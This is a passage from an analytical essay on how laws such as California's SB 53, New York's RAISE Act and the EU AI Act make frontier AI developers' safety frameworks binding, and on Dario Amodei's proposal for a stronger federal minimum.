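A third view, besides Karnofsky's defence of public goals and his critics' attack on them, is that companies should set their own goals but not their own minimum. A company knows best what it could build in the next two years, so it can sensibly choose its own targets. But if it also decides what it must do today, it can change the rule when the rule becomes expensive. A minimum that binds every developer would also remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, because a careful company would no longer pay for safeguards its rivals skip. Amodei now makes this argument himself: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

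An outside monitor also needs the power to punish. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

A legislature can set the minimum itself, as American drinking-water law does for arsenic, or it can let each company write its own and punish the company for breaking it. American states have chosen the second approach, which is easier to enact because legislators don't have to work out how secure model weights should be.

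### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

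A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

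SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of models used only in-house. It doesn't set a standard for how good the approach must be. For example, a company has to explain how it protects its weights, but it can decide which attackers to protect them from.

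The law adds several duties of disclosure:

- When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
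- No frontier developer may punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law.

SB 53 also contains a stretch goal. It says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in the reports they publish with new models.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and removed the assessments of internal models from public view. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

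### A missed safeguard and a missed goal

Suppose the company in the stolen-weights example is a large frontier developer. In its SB 53 framework, it promises to have an outside firm try to break in every year. In a separate public roadmap, it sets a goal of securing the weights against states by the end of 2029. The company skips the 2029 break-in test and has not finished its defences against states when 2030 begins.

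California can punish the company for skipping the test, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general would not have to prove that a theft occurred. The state cannot punish the company merely for missing the goal, because neither the law nor the framework required the company to reach it.

| What the company does | Can California penalize it under SB 53? |
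|---|---|
| Skips the yearly test that its framework promises | Yes |
| Misses the 2029 goal in its roadmap | No |
| Announces that it reached the goal when it knows it did not | Yes, for a misleading statement |
| Removes the test from its framework in advance and publishes a justification within 30 days | Probably not |
| Fails to report that a gang copied the weights, if nobody was hurt | Probably not |

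The ban on misleading statements covers whatever a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it should extend to voluntary roadmaps and progress reports. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It would therefore be hard to punish a developer for a grade such as "broadly achieved" unless internal records showed that its staff thought otherwise.

The fourth row shows the law's main weakness as a source of minimums. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text with a justification, but SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good or anyone to approve the change. The law can catch a company that breaks a commitment before amending it, but it doesn't prevent a company from weakening the commitment first. The last row follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights only if it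 results in death or injury.

The boundary between the two documents is also less certain than the example suggests. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary safety policy counts as one whatever the company calls it. If a company put its stretch goal inside the statutory framework with the words "we will aim to", it could comply by making a genuine attempt, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it hadn't.

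A company that drafts its own rules is likely to benefit from any ambiguity in them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required at the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied.

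The state's first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, so there is little official information yet on how well the law works.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a minimum closer to what critics of voluntary frameworks want. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

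The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, follows California instead. From 1 January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold.

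New York is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers. The office can also write further rules, so it could make vague frameworks more specific without waiting for the legislature. Private citizens can't sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

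New York enacted a legal limit on how dangerous a released model could be but replaced it before it took effect. California's proposed limit never became law. Part of the difficulty, as Hochul objected, is that "unreasonable risk" leaves a developer unsure what it must do. But a precise list of defences may soon be out of date, as Anthropic found with its own early policies.

### The European Union's AI Act

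The EU has gone further towards setting a minimum from outside the companies. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The law imposes these duties, so a company can't escape them by writing a weaker framework.

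A Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies much of the meaning of words such as "adequate". Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They made a similar promise in Seoul, but the European Commission can examine whether they keep this one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta declined.

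The code is formally voluntary. Developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories choose their own acceptance criteria, much as they choose their own thresholds in California, but they will find it harder to rely on a loophole in the wording. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code calls "purposive interpretation" particularly important because AI is developing so rapidly. Regulators should read the code's commitments in light of their aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

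| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who decides how much safety is enough? | The company | The company, though a state office can add rules | The company at first, then the Commission |
| Who enforces? | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office | European Commission |
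| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It has had these powers for four months, so it is too early to tell how demanding its minimum will be.

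### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy on what best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it, and the new framework would show how it complied with the law. OpenAI divides its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework the same way.

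There are good reasons to keep a company's own minimum separate from its legal requirements. Laws define catastrophe differently, and a company may worry about dangers that they leave out. Laws can also cover dangers that a company's own thresholds do not. SB 53 names cyberattacks, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers them, but the RSP's table of thresholds has no row for them. To that extent, the law has widened what Anthropic must address.

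Keeping the RSP separate from the statutory framework also limits Anthropic's liability. If they were the same document, each departure from it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to object to every ambitious sentence. The separation lets the company experiment in the RSP and promise only what it is sure to do in the statutory framework. But readers may not realise that the state is less likely to enforce the RSP, which is the document they hear more about.

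### Whether liability makes companies promise less

SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own promises but doesn't require those promises to be demanding. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, using vaguer words, or moving a promise from its framework to a list of goals. Companies with climate targets have reacted this way. Their lawyers became more cautious about pledges, and JBS's settlement with New York required the company to call its target a "goal".

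Anthropic's rewrite is probably not another example, although it replaced binding promises with goals less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. By the time of the rewrite, Anthropic also had a separate framework for SB 53, so it did not need to weaken the RSP to limit its liability.

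The fines are too small to explain much either. One million dollars is about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares. But if the attorney general found that a company had broken its safety rules, losing customers and staff might hurt the company far more than the fine, so the fear of liability could still influence what it writes.

The relabelling argument is therefore plausible but unproven for AI. SaferAI graded 12 frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so its grades could be used to test the argument. If the statutory frameworks scored worse on the same criteria, especially for companies that operate in California, the critics would have better evidence. A law that set the minimum itself would largely avoid the problem, because a company could not lower its obligations by rewriting its promises.

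### When a goal becomes a misleading statement

Older laws can apply to public goals that SB 53 does not cover, but only when a company misleads someone. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers. It sued the Wyndham hotel group in 2012, partly because Wyndham's privacy policy promised to protect guests' data with "industry standard practices". Hackers had broken in three times and accessed the details of more than 600,000 payment cards. Wyndham settled in 2015 and paid no fine, but agreed to yearly audits of its card security for 20 years.

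A developer might face a similar case if it told customers its weights were safe from criminals while knowing that its defences were poor. A statement that it hoped to stop state hackers by 2029 would be much harder to challenge, unless the developer had no real plan to try.

Securities law matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Investors who bought shares in its initial offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive. For most later statements, investors would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about the truth, and that they lost money as a result.

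American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, although the statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's practice of attaching a confidence level to its goals could help here, because a reader who knows that the company has only "moderate confidence" in a goal can hardly claim that it guaranteed success. Australia's Federal Court gave weight to similar warnings when it ruled in favour of Santos.

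Courts often dismiss vague statements about values as "puffery", which no sensible investor would rely on. But specific safety claims can expose a company to expensive lawsuits. The American coal company Massey Energy had told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued, alleging that its safety figures were misleading, and the company's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million.

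That is far more than SB 53 could impose for a false statement, but it came after a disaster and a fall in the share price. A missed deadline for an internal security project probably wouldn't affect customers or investors enough to support a case. These laws can therefore make companies more careful about what they say, but they don't set a minimum for companies to meet.

### Washington and the states

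Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order alone could not repeal those laws.

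Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state laws. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but in exchange it would do more for safety by imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

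A federal law could set a floor, which would apply nationwide and let California demand more, or a ceiling, which would bar California from demanding more even if the federal standard turned out to be too low.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

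### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 asks for a legal minimum much stronger than any American law now in force. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises its main elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security.
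- The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

The remaining element is a speed limit, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to examine the stronger model. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power, because thresholds reward a developer for making its models safer. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train.

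Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

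Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the plan. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. As in the RSP, Anthropic does less on its own than it recommends for everyone.

The November plan also goes beyond Anthropic's earlier proposals, since it would let an agency stop a training run even without an imminent danger. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In October, the company reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent catastrophic risks. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics called that draft autocratic and said it would let technology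 firms decide how many deaths were acceptable.

### "Regulatory capture" and other objections

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. A leading developer could gain from strict rules if it had already paid for testing and security that a newcomer could not afford. The risk would be greatest if Anthropic helped write thresholds that its own models had already passed.

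The details of the plan only partly support the charge. A waiting period most hurts a company whose best model is about to speed up its research, and that company could well be Anthropic. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training. But Amodei's interests and the public's could still differ on where to set the thresholds and who may conduct the tests, so Congress has reason to take advice on both from people who don't work for a developer.

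Sacks had raised a different objection in September, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as proof that the companies were bluffing. They do not need permission, as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show. But the objection doesn't answer Amodei's argument for a rule that also binds developers unwilling to slow down. Amodei noted that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

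In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares. He doesn't think anyone should rely on the industry to restrain itself. This is an argument against letting Amodei design the rules, but it supports giving a regulator the power to impose real penalties.

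OpenAI has been less specific about enforcement. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on the day Amodei published his essay, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Their proposal therefore leaves open who could stop a developer that refused to take part.

Even a well-designed law depends on the people who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require a government centre, CAISI, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. The institute suggested that, with about five frontier developers to examine, government testers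 might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.
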